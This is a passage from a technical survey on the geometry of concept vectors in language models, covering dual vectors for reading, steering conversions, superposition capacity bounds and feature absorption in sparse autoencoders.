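The participation ratio depends on the choice of concepts as much as on the model. Scherbakov and colleagues chose their concepts for AI safety and alignment, and many pairs set a desirable behaviour against an undesirable one, such as collaboration against sabotage. A list like this will produce a strong valence mode in any model that represents the difference between good and bad. The list also covers topics unevenly, with 20 pairs on alignment and misalignment, 19 on truthfulness and deception and 36 on reasoning, but no classes for animals, foods or countries. Adding 1,036 vectors orthogonal to the existing ones and to each other would raise the participation ratio from 10.3 to about 41 without changing the model or the original vectors.

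The count can also be low when concepts are not contrasted with opposites. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester or ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the mean over all roles. Explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026). The leading component separated roles close to the default assistant from fantastical ones. Lu and colleagues also found few dimensions when they repeated the procedure with 240 character traits.

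Roles are still a narrow topic, though, and the method adds some overlap. If a model played a role fully in some answers and only partly in others, the role could get two vectors, which are probably similar. The role study makes it less likely that the pairing with opposites caused the low count, but the narrowness of the list could still explain it.

Sparse autoencoders give a broader comparison because nobody selects their directions by topic. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that the variance of these directions falls off as a power law, more unevenly than for random vectors. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported exponents between −0.54 and −0.72. If such a law held across all 4,096 dimensions, the participation ratio would be between about 400 and 1,450. The comparison is rough because learning the same direction twice does little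 to improve an autoencoder, so training tends to spread the directions out. Even so, the gap between this range and 10.3 suggests that much of the low figure comes from the choice of concepts. The 10.3 figure describes alignment contrasts and is a poor guide to concepts in general.

### Overlap that helps reconstruction

The choice of concepts can explain why a list contains many related ones, but not why a model gives related concepts overlapping vectors. A model with thousands of dimensions could make a thousand vectors orthogonal. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tested one possible reason for the overlap, using a small network whose concepts are known exactly.

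The concepts were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, without common function words. Each of about 1.6 million training examples was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which words occurred in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. An autoencoder had to compress this list into m numbers, typically between 200 and 1,000, and then restore it. It gives each word i a vector wᵢ with m entries and reconstructs the word as

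ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ).

Here fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum runs over all other words and is the interference from them. If the words occur independently, this interference is noise, and the network does best with small inner products. But if two words often occur together, the presence of one is evidence for the other, so a positive inner product can improve the reconstruction.

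As an invented example, let "Christmas" have a squared length of 0.6, an inner product of 0.5 with "December" and a constant of −0.4. The network reconstructs "Christmas" as 0.2 when it occurs alone, as 0.7 when "December" is also present, and as 0.1 when only "December" is present. The overlap improves the reconstruction when both words occur, and the negative constant reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1 when only "December" occurs.

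The trained network behaved this way. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test examples that contained it, and the figure for "Christmas" was also 81%. The network hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when the word appeared on its own.

Overlap also reduces the total squared weight required. Giving each of 10,000 words its own vector of about unit length requires about 10,000, while projecting all the words onto a shared m-dimensional subspace requires only m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore encourages shared directions. At m = 800, the clusters of related words had weakened, and weight decay restored them.

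A linear decoder can sometimes recover concepts whose vectors overlap. The vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in their two leading components, and none was orthogonal to the others. Yet a linear decoder recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, so the vectors must span more than the plane of the circle. In the network with m = 800, however, a linear decoder reached an R² threshold of 0.5 for only the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached it only with the ReLU, and more than half of the vocabulary did not reach it either way.

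The experiment shows that correlated data and limited space are enough to produce overlap, but they may not explain the modes of Qwen3-8B, which predicts text instead of restoring lists of words. A two-layer transformer developed similar clusters and a circle of months, but it was trained to report which words had appeared so far, which is also a form of reconstruction.

### Overlap that matches human ratings

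If overlap reflects how concepts go together in the world, it should also resemble the associations that people make. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) tested this with a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. They rated 360 words on 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. Each word received an average of 24 ratings on each scale.

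The researchers computed a vector for each word by averaging a model's activations over four prompts, such as "Define the word". They computed a vector for each scale by averaging the differences within ten pairs of antonyms. The main models were Llama 3.2 3B (layer 8) and Llama 3.1 70B (layer 40). The words' inner products with a scale vector correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8.

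Comparing the scales with each other matters more for whether the vectors form a basis. If people who rate a word as beautiful also tend to rate it as good, the two scales correlate in the survey. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that these correlations closely predicted the cosines between the scale vectors. The first three components explained more than 45% of the variance of the 32 vectors in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with the 9.4% that any three would explain if the vectors were orthogonal. The participation ratio can therefore be at most about 13 in the small model and 19 in the large one, out of a possible 32.

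The first component ran from positive to negative in the models, as it did in the survey. The first three components together spanned a subspace similar to the survey's, although the second and third did not match individually. Qwen models gave similar results. The lower share in the 70B model may mean that it separates the scales better, but noise could also have contributed, since each scale vector was computed from only ten word pairs.

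The match with human ratings makes it unlikely that the overlaps are just estimation errors. It doesn't show whether the model benefits from them, because text written by people would carry the same associations either way. But the overlaps affect the model's output. When Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word towards one end of a scale, the word's ratings on other scales also shifted, and they shifted more on scales whose vectors had a higher cosine with the steered scale's vector.

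## Reading and steering with overlapping concept vectors

Overlap between concept vectors causes problems for reading as well as for steering. An inner product with one concept vector also responds to every other concept whose vector overlaps with it.

In Qwen3-8B, the vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues computed for "warmth vs coldness" and "empathy vs indifference" have a cosine of 0.943. Scale both to length 1 and call them v₁ and v₂. Suppose that subtracting a reference from an activation gives exactly v₁, so the result contains one unit of warmth and no empathy. The inner products of the result with v₁ and v₂ are 1 and 0.943. A researcher who treats the vectors as orthogonal axes would conclude that the text is almost as empathetic as it is warm.

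### Dual vectors

Correct readings require a dual vector for each concept. Its inner product is 1 with its own concept vector and 0 with every other concept vector in the set. The inverse of the Gram matrix gives the weights:

dual₁ = 9.03 v₁ − 8.51 v₂
dual₂ = 9.03 v₂ − 8.51 v₁

The inner products of the activation v₁ with these two vectors are 1 and 0, as they should be.

Dual vectors give noisier readings than v₁. Each dual vector has a length of about 3.0. If an activation contains uncorrelated noise of equal variance in every coordinate, the variance of a reading is proportional to the squared length of the reading vector. The variance therefore grows about ninefold, and a researcher would have to average about nine times as many activations to get the same precision as with v₁.

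The errors in the two readings are also strongly linked, with a correlation of −0.943. When the warmth reading is too high, the empathy reading is usually too low. The sum of the two coordinates is therefore precise, with a noise variance of only 1.03, but their difference has a variance of 35. The ratio between these variances is 34, which is the condition number of the Gram matrix, (1 + 0.943)/(1 − 0.943). (The condition number of the vectors themselves, as defined for singular values, is the square root of this, 5.8.)

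For k linearly independent concept vectors, stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix V and let h be the activation. The Gram matrix is G = VVᵀ, and

coordinates = G⁻¹Vh.

The rows of G⁻¹V are the dual vectors, and the squared length of each is the matching diagonal entry of G⁻¹. Each dual vector points along the part of its concept vector that no weighted sum of the others can reproduce, and its length is 1 divided by the length of that part. For warmth, that part has length 0.33, so its dual vector has length 3.0. If the concept vectors are linearly dependent, G has no inverse and there are no dual vectors.

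Errors in the concept vectors also matter more for dual vectors. If the noise in each concept vector is about 0.05 times its length, as in the Feature Stories data, the direction of the warmth vector is uncertain by about 3 degrees. The part that distinguishes warmth from empathy has a length of only 0.33 and noise of about 0.07, so the direction of the dual vector is uncertain by about 12 degrees.

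Each dual vector, and therefore each coordinate, also depends on which other concepts the researcher included. In the earlier example with formality, politeness and past tense, the dual vector for formality is (1, −1.33, 0), so the activation (2, 3, 5) has a formality coordinate of −2. Without politeness, the dual vector is (1, 0, 0) and the coordinate is 2.

When there are fewer concepts than dimensions, other vectors also give readings of 1 and 0, because adding anything orthogonal to all the concept vectors to a dual vector doesn't change its readings. The dual vector is the shortest of these vectors, so it is best for uncorrelated noise. If the noise has an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the least noisy coordinates are (VΣ⁻¹Vᵀ)⁻¹VΣ⁻¹h. This formula uses the spread of the activations, much as a linear discriminant does.

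### When 0.943 may be the right answer

The empathy reading of 0.943 is false only if the activation contains no empathy. The warmth vector is an average over warm stories, which usually involve some empathy, so the vector probably contains some too. For a typical warm story, the correct empathy reading may therefore be high rather than 0.

The dual vector measures something narrower, the amount of empathy beyond what usually comes with warmth. It can be interpreted like a regression coefficient, which gives the effect of one variable with the others held fixed. To find out which reading matches human judgement, a researcher needs texts that have one quality without the other, such as a description of a curt doctor who understands a patient's fear.

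### Three ways to reduce the noise

The first remedy is to regularise by replacing G⁻¹ with (G + λI)⁻¹ for some positive λ. This makes the reading vectors shorter, but they no longer separate the concepts completely. The second is to merge the two concepts into one, using the direction of v₁ + v₂. The table shows each method's results for the activation v₁, with the noise variance of the plain inner product set to 1.

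| Method | Warmth | Empathy | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner products | 1 | 0.943 | 1 |
| Dual vectors | 1 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Regularised, λ = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Merged concept | 0.99 (joint reading) | – | 1 |

Regularising makes sense when some confusion between the concepts is tolerable. The researcher can choose λ by checking the readings on labelled texts. Merging suits an application that never has to tell the two concepts apart, such as a filter for hostile replies. Merging discards information, because the difference between these two vectors was more than four times the typical noise.

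A third option is to project the activation onto the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂ and report the length of the projection, which is 1 here. This length measures how strongly the text expresses the pair of concepts, without dividing the amount between them. Any two independent vectors in the plane would give the same length.

### Reading vectors and steering vectors

Adding v₁ to an activation raises its warmth coordinate by 1 and leaves its empathy coordinate unchanged. Adding dual₁ raises warmth by 9.03 and lowers empathy by 8.51, so dual₁ is correct for reading warmth but a poor choice for changing warmth alone. v₁ and dual₁ are equal only when the concept vectors are orthogonal and have length 1.

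Steering vectors and reading vectors also transform differently when activations are rescaled. If we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 10, the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), while the reading vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1).

Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert reading vectors into steering vectors consistently in all coordinate systems. In two dimensions, for example, the reading vector (1, 0) stays the same if we double the second coordinate of every activation, or if we add the first coordinate to the second. A consistent rule would have to assign it a steering vector that also stays the same under both changes. But the first change alters every steering vector with a nonzero second entry, and the second alters every one with a nonzero first entry, so only the zero vector stays the same under both.

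Converting a probe into a steering direction requires an inner product, so anyone who adds probe weights to an activation has chosen one, usually the ordinary dot product. Yao and colleagues point to Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method for making answers more truthful, which compared probe weights and mean differences as steering directions. It scaled each step by the spread of the activations along the chosen direction. This keeps the step size consistent when all coordinates are rescaled together, but the conversion still relies on the dot product.

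Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, derive a conversion from the model's own output probabilities. It applies at the last layer, where the unembedding vectors are also reading vectors. Their method, dual steering, has three steps:

1. Average the unembedding vectors of all tokens, weighted by the model's current probabilities.
2. Add a multiple of the probe to this average.
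3. Find the activation whose token probabilities produce the new average.

For a small step, dual steering amounts to adding C⁻¹w to the activation, where w is the probe and C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current next-token probabilities. The right steering vector for a given probe therefore changes with the context. The causal inner product uses a similar formula but weights all tokens equally.

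Park and colleagues prove that dual steering finds, among all activations that give the probe a chosen value, the one whose token probabilities diverge least from the original ones. After "He is my", for example, an ideal step from male to female moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves the probability of "friend" unchanged. The proof assumes that the probe gives the concept's correct probability for every activation, which is a strong assumption for activations far from the training data.

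In one example, Gemma-3-4B is given a sentence that ends in "build and", and the probe distinguishes base verbs from third-person verbs. Partway through steering, adding the probe directly shifted much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". Dual steering shifted probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In another example, "a photo of one cat" is steered from cat to dog in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. With the direct method, a picture of both a cat and a dog temporarily became the best match, while dual steering avoided this.

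### Removing the overlap before steering

A common way to limit side effects is to orthogonalise the steering vector by subtracting the part that lies in the span of the other concept vectors. For warmth and empathy, this leaves v₁ − 0.943 v₂, which is 0.111 times dual₁. Orthogonalised steering therefore adds a scaled dual vector. The table compares the effects of adding each vector once.

| Vector added | Inner products with warmth and empathy | Coordinates of warmth and empathy |
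|---|---|---|
| v₁ | +1 and +0.943 | +1 and 0 |
| v₁ − 0.943 v₂ | +0.111 and 0 | +1 and −0.943 |

Whether the raw or the orthogonalised vector isolates warmth better depends on how later layers read the activation. If they respond to the coordinates, the raw vector changes only warmth, while the orthogonalised one also suppresses empathy. If they respond to the inner products, the raw vector increases both concepts and the orthogonalised one increases only warmth. Researchers can't tell which case holds from the angle between the vectors, so they have to steer and measure the effect on both concepts. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that side effects grew with the cosine, which looks more like the second case.

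Orthogonalised steering also needs larger steps, which are more likely to make the text incoherent. Raising the inner product with warmth by 1 requires adding nine times the orthogonalised vector, which moves the activation a distance of 3.0 instead of 1.

When concepts are related in meaning, the subtraction can remove most of what the researcher wanted. Orthogonalising "purchase" against its synonym "buy" leaves mainly the differences between the two words, such as formality. Adding the result would make a text more formal without making it more about buying things. If a concept vector is exactly a weighted sum of the others, as a parent concept's vector can be of the vectors for its complete set of children, the subtraction leaves a zero vector, which has no effect when added.

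Another problem arises when one concept is a category that contains the other. Let the animal vector be (2, 0, 0) and the dog vector (2, 2, 0), and suppose that the membership conditions for hierarchies hold exactly. The part of the dog vector orthogonal to the animal vector is dog − animal, or (0, 2, 0). Adding this part raises the scores of dog words by 4, lowers the scores of other animal words by 4, and leaves the scores of non-animal words unchanged.

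This request makes sense in a text that is already about an animal, where it makes the animal more likely to be a dog. But in a text about furniture, the model might give dog words a probability of 1%, other animal words 1% and everything else 98%. After steering, dog words have a probability of about 36%, so the probability of an animal word has risen from 2% to at least 36%, even though the inner product with the animal vector hasn't changed. No other steering vector could raise dog words to 36% while keeping animal words at 2%, because every dog word is also an animal word. Asking for more of a dog while holding animal fixed is coherent only if other animal words have enough probability to shift to dog words.

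### Orthogonal vectors for neckties and moustaches

Side effects are easier to avoid when concepts merely tend to occur together. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied such cases in image models. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, neckties and beards mostly appear in pictures of men, so their concept vectors overlap. The method adjusts all the vectors together to minimise

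L = L(concepts) + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The first term measures how well the vectors fit the labelled activations. The second sums the squared differences between the table of cosines, CCᵀ, and the identity matrix I, which is zero off the diagonal. The weight α balances the two terms.

The vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal, and their average accuracy at separating images with and without an attribute fell only slightly. The change in accuracy varied by concept. In one model, accuracy rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". A small α slightly improved average accuracy, but a very large one reduced it sharply because the vectors then only had to be orthogonal to one another.

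The second term rewarded orthogonality, and an orthogonal set was always available because the space had many more dimensions than there were concepts. The orthogonality is therefore not a finding about the models. These vectors also differ from dual vectors, which are orthogonal to the other concepts' original vectors but can still overlap strongly with each other (dual₁ and dual₂ have a cosine of −0.943).

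Steering gives better evidence that the adjustment was useful. When Erogullari and colleagues added the original necktie vector in an image generator, moustaches and glasses also appeared in their example pictures. The adjusted vector added the necktie and changed the face much less.

They also ran a controlled test of removal. They put a timestamp on 40% of the training photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to treat the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. Half of the photographs with a timestamp also had a white box, as did 10% of those without. Removing the original timestamp vector from the activations made the classifier much less accurate on clean photographs. Removing the adjusted vector preserved that accuracy and made the classifier more accurate on photographs with a timestamp.

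In both tests, the concepts can vary separately. A person can wear a necktie without a moustache, and a picture can have a timestamp without a box. The results support orthogonalising when the overlap comes from the examples, but they give little reason to expect it to work as well for dog and animal, or in language models.

### Why steering fails on some prompts

Even a good vector for a single concept doesn't work on every text. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun measured how steering changed the score of the answer that matched the behaviour, relative to the opposite answer. Steering raised this relative score on average, but lowered it on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

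Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose training pairs differed in similar directions. The steering vector is the mean of the pairs' difference vectors, so dividing its length by their average length gives their average cosine with it, weighted by length. The difference vectors were on average about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable, which gives average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. So even where steering works well, a typical pair differs in a direction about 60 degrees from the steering vector.

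The vectors from Braun's seven prompt types had pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer with each prompt type, but the questions that were easy to steer varied much more. For some pairs of prompt types, the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. The exact direction of the vector therefore partly determines which questions steering fails on, even when the average effect doesn't depend on it.

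*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to overlap between concepts. For each prompt, the paper defines an axis from the model's activation to its activation for the same prompt with an added instruction to express the concept. A steering vector averaged over many prompts will deviate from the axis of any particular prompt. The part of the vector perpendicular to the axis mixes contributions from the target concept and others, and can help or hinder steering depending on its direction. The paper summarises these perpendicular directions in a plane, so the axis, the plane and the angle within it describe a cylinder.

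If there are more concepts than dimensions, many combinations of concepts produce the same axis. Gao and colleagues prove that, as a result, knowing the axis and the steering vector is not enough to predict whether the vector's component perpendicular to the axis will help.

They tested the idea on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the sideways part, the concept took a higher steering strength to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. They then compared pairs of prompts steered towards the same concept. Prompts with similar axes did not respond more similarly. The correlation between the cosine of the axes and the difference in the strength required was −0.034.

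This shows that steering results are hard to predict from the axis, but it is weak evidence for the cylinder. Any vector can be split into a part along an axis and a sideways part, and the sideways contributions to the axis cancel by definition. A correlation near zero could also come from noisy ratings by the judging model or from non-linear processing in later layers.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

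Steering tests also don't determine which vector represents a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the effect of a small steering vector v on the output scores by Jv, where J is a matrix that depends on the prompt. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n, then v and v + n have the same effect in this approximation. We then can't tell from the output which of the two the model uses, or what angle the concept's vector makes with those of other concepts.

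The experiments covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. The cosine similarity between difference-in-means vectors and principal-component vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

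These differences might also be small because a random vector of length 1 hardly matters when the steering vector is much longer. Two nearly opposite vectors will give similar scores if neither has much effect at the chosen strength, so a convincing test must also show that both clearly change the output compared with no steering. The argument about J is sound for a single prompt, but n is undetectable in general only if Jn = 0 for every prompt.

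Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, has more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each make it answer ordinary questions with computer code. The search started from one such vector at layer 8. Gradient descent then optimized each new vector to produce layer-16 activations similar to those from the first, while keeping it orthogonal to all the vectors already found. The vectors became less effective late in the 800s, and later ones mostly led to refusals or to answers the model would normally refuse to give.

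The linear argument can't easily explain so many working orthogonal vectors. If they all worked because they shared one effective part, each would need a component along it. The squared cosines between any direction and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors have a typical cosine of at most 0.035 with the shared part. The new vectors had lengths of around 20, so their typical component along it would be at most about 0.7. The original vector had length 7, so only about 1% of its squared length could have mattered. Non-linear processing between layers 8 and 16 seems a more likely explanation.

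The model may not use these directions when it writes code on its own. The new vectors lost their effect when scaled down to length 7, which suggests that they push activations outside their normal range. Alternatively, the model may store a common behaviour in several redundant ways. Checking whether activations from ordinary code have large components along these vectors would help distinguish the two explanations.

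Either way, the case challenges the idea of one vector per concept, at least if a concept vector is any vector that produces the right behaviour. The 800 vectors form an orthogonal basis of their span, yet all produce the same behaviour. A researcher could extend them to a basis of the whole activation space, and about 40% of its vectors would make the model write code.

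## What to use when the concepts do not form a basis

When concept vectors are linearly dependent, or nearly so, a researcher can drop some until the rest form a usable basis, but that loses concepts. Other descriptions keep all the concepts but lack a property of a basis, such as unique coordinates or axes that apply to the whole space.

### More directions than dimensions

A model that stores concepts in superposition uses more directions than it has dimensions, so its activations no longer have unique coordinates. Take three vectors in the plane:

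- a = (1, 0)
- b = (0, 1)
- c = (0.6, 0.8)

The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 1.2a + 1.6b and 2c. If we know that texts express only a few concepts at a time, we can choose the description with the fewest nonzero weights, which is 2c. No other description uses a single concept, because no two of the vectors are parallel.

Requiring a decomposition to use few concepts doesn't always make it unique. The activation (1, 1) equals a + b, 0.25a + 1.25c and 1.67c − 0.33b, each of which uses two concepts. Even if the text expresses a and b, we can't identify that pair from the activation alone.

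A general rule covers both cases. An activation has at most one description with fewer than s/2 concepts, where s is the number of vectors in the smallest linearly dependent group in the list. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of fewer than s vectors that equals zero, so those vectors would be a smaller dependent group. In the plane example s is 3, so the rule applies only to descriptions with a single concept.

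In a space with 4,096 dimensions, s can be as large as 4,097, which would guarantee that no two different descriptions with up to 2,048 concepts each produce the same vector. Relations between concepts can make s much smaller. If the animal vector is a weighted average of the mammal and bird vectors, s is at most 3, however many dimensions the space has. The rule also doesn't account for noise, which matters when two vectors are almost parallel, as with synonyms.

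### How many concepts fit

The number of dimensions a model needs depends on the method used to read the concepts from its activations. Garg and colleagues compare two methods for reading m concepts when at most k are active at once. The table shows how the number of dimensions grows for each method, ignoring constant factors.

| Way of reading | Enough dimensions | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|
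| Search for the weights with the smallest total size | k log(m/k) | – |
| One linear probe per concept, with a fixed maximum error | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

The search comes from compressed sensing and finds the weights that reproduce the activation with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the plane example it correctly returns 2c, with a sum of 2, rather than 1.2a + 1.6b, with a sum of 2.8. For (1, 1) it returns 0.25a + 1.25c even if the text expresses a and b, because two dimensions are too few for the guarantee to apply.

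For linear probes, Garg and colleagues use random vectors of length 1 and read each concept with its own vector. If all cosines between different vectors are below ε/k, each active concept adds less than ε/k to the reading of another, so the total error stays below ε when at most k concepts are active. Their proof implies that about 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions are enough for m concepts. By this formula, 4,096 dimensions are enough to read a million concepts with an error below 0.5, provided that no more than four are active at once.

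That guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign, but errors from random directions mostly cancel. With 100 active concepts, each present in amount 1, the typical error is about √(100/4,096), or 0.16.

The lower bound applies to every arrangement of vectors. The matrix of inner products between the probes and the concept vectors has rank at most d, but a matrix with ones on the diagonal and very small numbers elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every large group of concepts therefore contains a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then implies that at least 2k concepts interfere with the reading of some concept. At least k of them shift the reading in the same direction, and their combined effect exceeds the allowed error.

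Doubling the number of active concepts therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for the search but roughly quadruples those for linear probes. Garg and colleagues also prove that the lower bound grows in the same way when concepts are either present or absent and each probe has a threshold and an activation function. The difference between search and linear probes matters because a layer of a neural network begins with a linear step, so it can't run a search each time it uses a concept.

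### Different directions for storing and reading

As in the example of "cat" and "happy", probes can read concepts accurately even if the concept vectors overlap. Garg and colleagues show how strong the overlap can be with a construction like this one:

storage vector for concept i = cᵢ + 3p
probe for concept i = cᵢ + 3q

For simplicity, suppose the vectors cᵢ, p and q are orthogonal and have length 1. The inner product of a probe with a storage vector is then 1 for the same concept and 0 for different concepts, so every reading is exact. Yet a concept's storage vector and its probe have a cosine of only 0.1, which puts them 84 degrees apart, while the storage vectors of two different concepts have a cosine of 0.9. With nearly orthogonal vectors, the same construction works for far more concepts than dimensions, with a small error in the readings.

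The construction needs long vectors, though (length about 3.2 here). Garg and colleagues prove that if all storage vectors and probes have length close to 1 and the error is close to zero, each concept's storage vector and probe point in nearly the same direction, and different concepts are nearly orthogonal. The 3q term is also unnecessary, because the probe cᵢ alone gives the same readings with a tenth of the noise variance.

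*Representational Capacity* tries to estimate how many directions fit into a real model. For Llama 2 7B, it sets the maximum overlap allowed between directions at a cosine of 0.0645, which is the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosines between the model's token embeddings. A formula fitted to artificial sets of vectors then gives about 40 million directions.

The estimate of 40 million directions is very uncertain. The artificial sets had at most 32,000 vectors, and the paper's simpler formula, which fits them almost as well, gives about two billion. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would also overlap less than the trained embeddings, scoring about 0.031 when measured in the same way. The paper argues instead that training packs embeddings better than chance would, but it compares a threshold that many token pairs exceed with the *largest* cosine in a random set. Room for 40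 million directions also doesn't mean that the model uses them, as the paper notes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers rarely know all of a model's concept vectors in advance, so they learn a dictionary of directions from activations. A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
reconstruction of h = W_dec f + b_dec

Here h is the activation, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries to zero. Each entry of f belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, which fires when its entry is above zero. W_enc holds a reading vector for each latent, and W_dec holds a storage vector for each. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the number or total size of the nonzero entries small.

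A trained autoencoder assigns each activation exactly one list f, so in that sense the coordinates are unique again. But they are coordinates in a learned dictionary, which changes with the training settings.

In feature splitting, a single latent of a small autoencoder corresponds to several latents of a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for words beginning with L in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, one that fired on lowercase "l" and one that fired on uppercase "L". Splitting is fairly harmless, because a researcher can combine the split latents to recover the original concept.

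### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues also described a more serious problem, feature absorption, which arises when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". They demonstrated it with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0. After this change, one latent fired for feature 0 only when feature 1 was absent, and the storage vector of another latent became the sum of features 0 and 1.

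The sparsity penalty causes this because an activation that contains both features needs two latents in the original dictionary but only one in the new one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly. If storage vectors have length 1, the total size of the entries falls from 2 to √2.

In this example, features 0 and 1 form an orthogonal basis of their plane, but the sparsity penalty selects a different basis of the same plane, consisting of feature 0 and the sum of both features. So sparsity can single out one description when the dictionary is fixed, but it may lead to the wrong dictionary when the dictionary is also learned from data with a hierarchy.

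The same thing happened in language models. Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of words and tested which latents tracked it. At layer 3, one latent fired on most words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". A different latent, which fired on variants of "short", had absorbed the first-letter information. The storage vector of this second latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, the second latent fired about five times as strongly as the main one.

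To check this, the team set the "short" latent to zero, which greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the probe direction from the latent's storage vector, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the part of the latent that pointed towards "starts with S".

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. No latent matched a linear probe at detecting the first letters of words. Latents in sparser autoencoders tended to miss more words that began with the right letter, while those in less sparse ones tended to fire on more words that didn't. A latent that seems to represent deception could likewise fail to fire on some kinds of deception, so a probe trained on labelled examples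 is a safer detector.

### Autoencoders designed for hierarchies

Later work has tried to predict or reduce these problems. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when a dictionary should represent a family of concepts by its parent alone. They also call this absorption, but Chanin and colleagues use the term for the reverse, where a child takes over the parent's role.

In their model, each child vector is a parent vector v of length 1 plus its own part of length α. If k children are active at once, representing each child separately costs λk, where λ is the penalty per active latent. Using only the parent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

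λ > α²k / (k − 1).

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and about 0.31 with five. With one active child, using the parent is never more efficient. This limits how far the theory applies to words, because a token for "apple" usually doesn't also stand for "banana" and "pear".

Zhang and colleagues tested the predicted pattern on WordNet families in autoencoders for Pythia-160m. For each family, they compared how well the storage vectors matched the parent direction and the children's directions. On held-out families, the gap between the two matches followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Random groups of words did not reproduce these values. The researchers developed this measure after finding that family size dominated an earlier, preregistered one. They also computed the family direction differently at the two layers,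 and the layer-6 version did not beat random groups at layer 11.

Another approach is to change the training by using a Matryoshka autoencoder, which contains nested dictionaries. Each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct activations on its own, which encourages the smallest to learn general directions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that nested dictionaries reduced absorption in an earlier experiment on an artificial tree of features.

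Some autoencoders also learn which latents are parents of which. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that it is not enough to check that the parent fires whenever the child does, because a latent that fires very often will pass as the parent of many unrelated ones. The paper adds a condition based on reconstruction. Absorption can also make the test miss a genuine parent, as when the latent for "starts with S" doesn't fire on "short".

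In 2025, Costa and colleagues proposed extracting hierarchical features with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses directions one at a time. It picks the dictionary vector that has the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that vector's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. For the activation (1.2, 1.6) in the plane example, the inner products with a, b and c are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Matching pursuit picks c, and subtracting 2c leaves zero, so a and b stay inactive.

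In a hierarchy, the algorithm can pick the animal vector first and then describe the remainder with a dog-specific vector. But for (1, 1) it picks c first, even though a + b is an exact description, and then needs small corrections from both a and b. The algorithm also can't prevent absorption by itself. If the dictionary contains a vector for animal and dog combined, that vector has the largest inner product for a dog, so the algorithm never reaches the animal vector.

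None of these methods yields one correct list of concepts. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether a uniquely correct dictionary exists. They cite a 2025 finding by Leask and colleagues that independently trained autoencoders decompose the same activations inconsistently.

### Weekdays on a circle

Some concepts, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, don't fit a dictionary of single directions. In an idealised version of the circle, each day is a vector of length 1 in a plane, about 51 degrees from the next. The seven vectors sum to zero and span only two dimensions, so any two determine the other five.

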